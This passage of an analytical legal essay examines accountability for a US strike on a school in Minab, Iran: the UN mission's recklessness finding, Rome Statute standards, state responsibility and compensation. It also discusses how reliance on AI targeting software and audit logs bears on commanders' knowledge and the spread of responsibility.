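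The prosecutor might struggle to identify a duty that the officer had breached. Formal target vetting is optional under US doctrine, and reviews by civilian-harm specialists were routine but not mandatory, so an officer who skipped both could argue that he had followed the rules. The general duty to verify targets still applied, but a court martial would have to establish what it required of that officer in that post in the days before the attack. Orenstein wants an analyst, lawyer or commander to remain accountable at the point of approval. Written rules on who must check what would make this much easier to enforce.

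### What the UN mission found

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran dates from 2022 and reports to the UN Human Rights Council. Its report on the Minab strike, A/HRC/63/61, also covers Iran's crackdown on the protests that began in December 2025. The mission published it on 17 September 2026, and the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a debate for 21 September.

The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission's findings rest on satellite images, videos, expert advice and interviews with 73 people. The 73 include witnesses to the crackdown, so probably far fewer knew about Minab. The mission applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". The International Criminal Court uses the same phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction.

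According to the mission, the building had been a school since 2016 and had signs identifying it as one, and there was no evidence of military use. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes the mission's conclusion that the strikes violated the principle of precaution and the duty to distinguish civilian from military objects.

Beyond these breaches of the law of war, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It wrote that the failure to update the data and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. It reached the same conclusion about a second US strike that day, which killed 22 people at a sports complex and in homes in the city of Lamerd. US Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

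The White House said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department gave the findings no credibility because it regards the council's record as anti-American and antisemitic. Neither reply addressed the evidence about the school. The charge of bias is also hard to reconcile with the report's accusation that Iran's authorities committed crimes against humanity.

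The report is not legally binding, and fact-finding missions cannot open criminal cases. National or international prosecutors could use its findings, but they would still need stronger evidence of what the people who planned the strike knew.

### Was it recklessness?

Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. Much depends on the attacker's state of mind:

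| State of mind | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | A commander knows that a building is a school and attacks it |
| Recklessness | A commander knows there is a substantial risk that it is a school and attacks without good reason to take that risk |
| Negligence | A commander does not notice the risk, but a careful officer would have |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | A commander makes every feasible check, and the results wrongly indicate a barracks |

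Negligence can put a state in breach of its duties, but it is generally not enough for a war crime. To make its case for a crime, the mission must therefore show recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. Someone who believed the target record and had never seen a reason to doubt it may have been careless without being aware that the building could be a school.

The mission relied on public statements by Trump and Hegseth as well as the failure to verify the target. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission's reference to a "deprioritization of civilian harm mitigation" by senior leaders, and reports that Hegseth had promised to dispense with "stupid rules of engagement". Such remarks may well have encouraged staff to take less care, but they are poor evidence of what an analyst or commander knew about one building in Minab.

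Two forums for law-of-war specialists published criticism within days. Rona, writing in Lawfare, found the mission's case on Iran's crimes against its own people convincing, but thought it could have said more to support its case against the United States. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), published in Opinio Juris, is blunter. It still calls the war an act of aggression and says the United States, Israel and Iran have all undoubtedly committed war crimes in it.

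The mission accused the attackers of an indiscriminate attack at Minab, even though two missiles were aimed at one building. Indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and the building was not a military objective, so the definition can be read to cover the strike. An accusation of deliberately attacking a civilian object would have been simpler, but it would have required evidence that the attackers knew the building was civilian. The mission did make that accusation against Israel over an air strike on Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026), but for Minab it apparently thought the evidence supported only recklessness. In March, Amnesty International (2026) had already set out conditions under which the Minab strike would amount to "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack".

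*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, accepts that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It considers the failures at Minab so apparent that the people responsible could hardly deny having intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The public evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because the people who approved the strike may never have looked at a recent image, where the playground was obvious.

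The US government may hold stronger evidence of awareness, including Central Command's memo on the risk of misidentification and the database warnings that CNN reportedly described. Commanders who saw these had reason to expect that some target records were wrong, even if nobody had the school in mind. A Lawfare article urged the US investigators to consider whether Hegseth's cuts had contributed to the attack. The investigators could also ask who had read Central Command's memo.

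### Why the Rome Statute may set a higher bar

The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. A separate provision covers hospitals and buildings dedicated to education or religion, provided they are not military objectives. The UN mission alleged an indiscriminate attack, but the treaty does not make launching one a separate crime.

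The general rule in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. A person must be aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's appeals judges have read as virtual certainty. A commander who orders a strike despite seeing a one-in-five chance that the building is a school would not meet that standard, even though the risk is serious. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so a sincere but careless belief that the Minab school was a barracks might be enough for an acquittal.

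In the Galić case, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness, though not mere negligence. An officer who suspected that a building was a school and fired anyway could therefore be guilty under that tribunal's approach but perhaps not under the International Criminal Court's.

The difference may be smaller in practice. ICC judges have accepted that an indiscriminate attack can sometimes qualify as an intentional attack on civilians, for example when the harm is so great that the attacker seems to have meant it. The Asser Institute suggests that judges can also infer knowledge from the circumstances. But Nasu (2025), writing about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, observes that even flagrant violations are not easy to prove during an armed conflict.

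These problems change when the attacker admits it knew what the building was. On 12 November 2026, Israel dropped two bombs on the surgery building at Nasser Hospital in Gaza and killed six people. The Israeli military said Hamas was using part of the building as a headquarters. In *The Nasser Hospital Strike Was A War Crime*, the commentator shaielbenephraim, who is not a lawyer, argues that the only open question is whether the hospital had lost its protection, which would depend on whether it was misused for military purposes and whether Israel gave a proper warning. Israel could not defend this strike by citing a mistaken database entry, because it does not claim to have mistaken the hospital for something else.

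The ICC's standard is mostly theoretical for Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but the prosecutor could then also investigate Iranian officials, including over the killing of protesters. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

### What the state owes

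A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. International law treats the conduct of a state's agencies and armed forces as the state's own, so it would not help the United States to argue that one agency kept the database and another chose the targets. State responsibility also doesn't generally require proof that anyone was reckless. A state breaches its duty to verify targets if it fails to make a feasible check.

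This distinction strengthens Trumbull's warning that the law of war cannot provide the immediate legal clarity that the public wants. He argues in the subtitle of his Just Security article that individual accountability should not obscure state responsibility for the strike. A criminal case depends on secret evidence of what particular officers believed, while the case against the state can rely more on public facts. Reuters found the school in a business listing, so US staff either did not make a simple search, or missed or ignored the result. Any of these would be hard to defend for a fixed target that planners had time to study.

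The law professors Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum also separate the two issues. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), published on 17 November, examines whether the available evidence shows a violation of the law of war. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published the next day, addresses US accountability. This order makes sense because a government can owe an explanation and reparation for a violation long before any court could decide who was personally at fault.

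Iran has taken its case to UN bodies. Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* quotes an Iranian deputy justice minister who relies partly on Article 38 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which concerns children in armed conflict. That is a weak basis for a claim against the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. The duties under customary law to distinguish military from civilian targets and to verify targets before a strike are a better basis.

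Finding a court to judge a strike is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. A 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States once provided that consent, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

A negotiated payment is more likely, though it may not come soon. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the same court. The two governments, which had no diplomatic relations, settled in 1996, almost eight years after the attack. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

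US law also allows the military to make ex gratia payments, which are voluntary and admit no fault. These can be very small. After Kunduz, the military paid about $6,000 for each death. Payments for Minab face a further obstacle because the law requires the local commander to determine that the recipient is friendly to the United States, and some of the school's families belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. A settlement between the governments could avoid that test, but individual payments to parents probably could not unless Congress changed it.

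### Relying on a system known to err

Tests of an AI system can give a commander a measured error rate, which is seldom available for a human informant or an old database. Having that rate makes it easier to tell what the commander knew.

The law does not require perfect sources, and the case for letting commanders rely on such a system is that every source is sometimes wrong. A commander who rejected software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time in favour of analysts who are wrong 5 per cent of the time would endanger more civilians.

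The case against a commander begins when the commander knows a system makes errors that would be easy to catch. Suppose a commander knows that 1 per cent of the targets a system proposes are civilian and approves 1,000 of them without further checks. About ten will be wrong, and the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 0.004 per cent. The commander can say that each building was 99 per cent likely to be military, but was almost certain to be ordering attacks on some civilian sites.

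It is unclear whether the law would consider the risk in each attack or the total across a campaign. Courts normally judge each attack separately, and they have good reason to. Otherwise any general who ordered a long bombing campaign would be a criminal merely for knowing that mistakes happen. But the total should matter when judging whoever decided to skip the check. If half an hour of an analyst's time per target would have removed most of the errors, the risk was hard to justify unless the attack could not wait. According to the Israeli officers who described Lavender, commanders accepted an error rate of about 10 per cent before the strikes began. If so, the people who approved that policy were better placed to weigh the risk than an officer who spent 20 seconds on one name.

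AI's speed complicates the question of which precautions are feasible. The Diplomatic Insight's *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap* argues that lawyers have interpreted "feasible" in light of the time a human commander needs to gather and judge information, and that machine-speed recommendations call for a new interpretation. The existing test may be able to handle AI without one. If the commander chose the pace, a shortage of time is a poor excuse for skipping checks on a building. AI can also make more precautions feasible. A force that can compare 1,000 records with public maps in an afternoon will find it harder to explain why it didn't do so.

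The law on recklessness also gives militaries a reason not to test their targeting software. If a military measures how often its software mistakes schools for barracks, its commanders gain knowledge that prosecutors could later use against them, whereas without the test they could say they knew of no particular risk. A legal duty to test the software would remove much of the advantage of not testing, because a state that remained ignorant would be in breach.

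A commander may also be wrong about what the software does. Some US staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If they were trained to expect this, their reliance on Maven would be easier to excuse, and the fault would lie more with whoever prepared or approved the training. If they had only assumed it, they would be closer to negligence.

### When many people each did a small part

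AI adds a software company to the agencies and officers who already share responsibility for a target. Each of them can point to somebody else:

| Participant at Minab | Possible failure | Likely defence | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database | Left the old entry uncorrected | Others chose the target and should have checked it | Discipline |
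| Palantir, which built Maven | Supplied software without an effective check for old data, or did not correct users' expectations | The government is responsible for the data | A contract dispute; a lawsuit by victims would probably fail |
| Analysts and targeting staff | Did not compare the record with an outside source | No rule required it, and the software gave no warning | Discipline or a charge under Article 92 |
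| Commander | Approved the target on an old record | Relied on a folder that others had reviewed | Discipline, an Article 92 charge, or a war crimes charge if aware of the risk |

Relatives of passengers on the airliner the Vincennes shot down sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A US appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. It held that in wartime US law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people the military directs force against, and that this also ruled out the claims against the companies. A lawsuit against Palantir over Minab would face the same obstacle.

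Knowledge of a mistake can also be split among several people. If the planners of the Minab strike did not know about the analyst's 2019 note, and the analyst did not know about the attack, no one had both the warning and the power to act on it. Criminal law does not normally combine what several people knew into one guilty mind. The law of state responsibility handles this better because the planners and the analyst all worked for the United States.

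The concern that AI scatters responsibility for strikes is partly overstated. Responsibility was just as scattered in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, long before such software existed. The officer who approves a strike has the same legal duties whether the target came from software or a paper map.

Software can spread responsibility for a mistaken strike even further. An analyst who writes a false statement in a target folder can explain where it came from. But if a language model omits the date of an old report when summarising it, the engineers did not write the summary, the analyst may not have noticed the omission, and the commander sees only the summary. Blaming only the commander could leave the cause of the error uncorrected. Militaries could reduce the problem by naming, for every target, who is responsible for the data, for checking the software's output and for the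 final decision.

### What logs could prove

A targeting system can record which sources it used, what scores and warnings it displayed, what each user opened, and how long they spent before approving a target. Such logs could help investigators distinguish between states of mind that otherwise look alike from outside:

| What the log shows | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A user opened a warning that the building might be a school, then approved it without another check | Recklessness |
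| The system gave no warning, and the user never opened the ten-year-old source | Negligence by the user, or by whoever designed the process |
| The user opened a recent image and a public map, and both indicated a barracks | An honest and reasonable mistake |

This could protect careful officers as well as expose careless ones. Investigators would also rely less on the memories of people with a reason to defend themselves. The inquiry into the Kunduz hospital strike could follow the crew's exchanges almost minute by minute, so the public knows who questioned the target and what answer they received.

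Logs record only what appeared on a screen. An analyst may have left a file open for ten minutes while on the telephone and never read it, and an experienced reviewer may need only one minute to find the problem. Staff who know that investigators may check their review times could leave files open longer without reading them or, worse, stop writing down doubts that might be used as evidence against them. Investigators should therefore treat a short review as a reason to ask questions, and look for patterns across hundreds of targets before drawing conclusions from one.

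The military would also have to preserve the software. Palantir changed Maven after Minab, so running the same record through today's version might produce a warning that nobody saw in February. Because a language model's answers vary, investigators would need the original answer, the documents it was based on and the model's version.

Secrecy is the strongest practical objection, because complete logs could reveal intelligence sources and targeting methods. The military could partly address this by giving an inspector general a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes with almost any edit. The inspector general could later check that nobody had altered the logs, without having to hold the secret material beforehand. A UN mission or a parent in Minab would still need the Pentagon's permission to read the logs.
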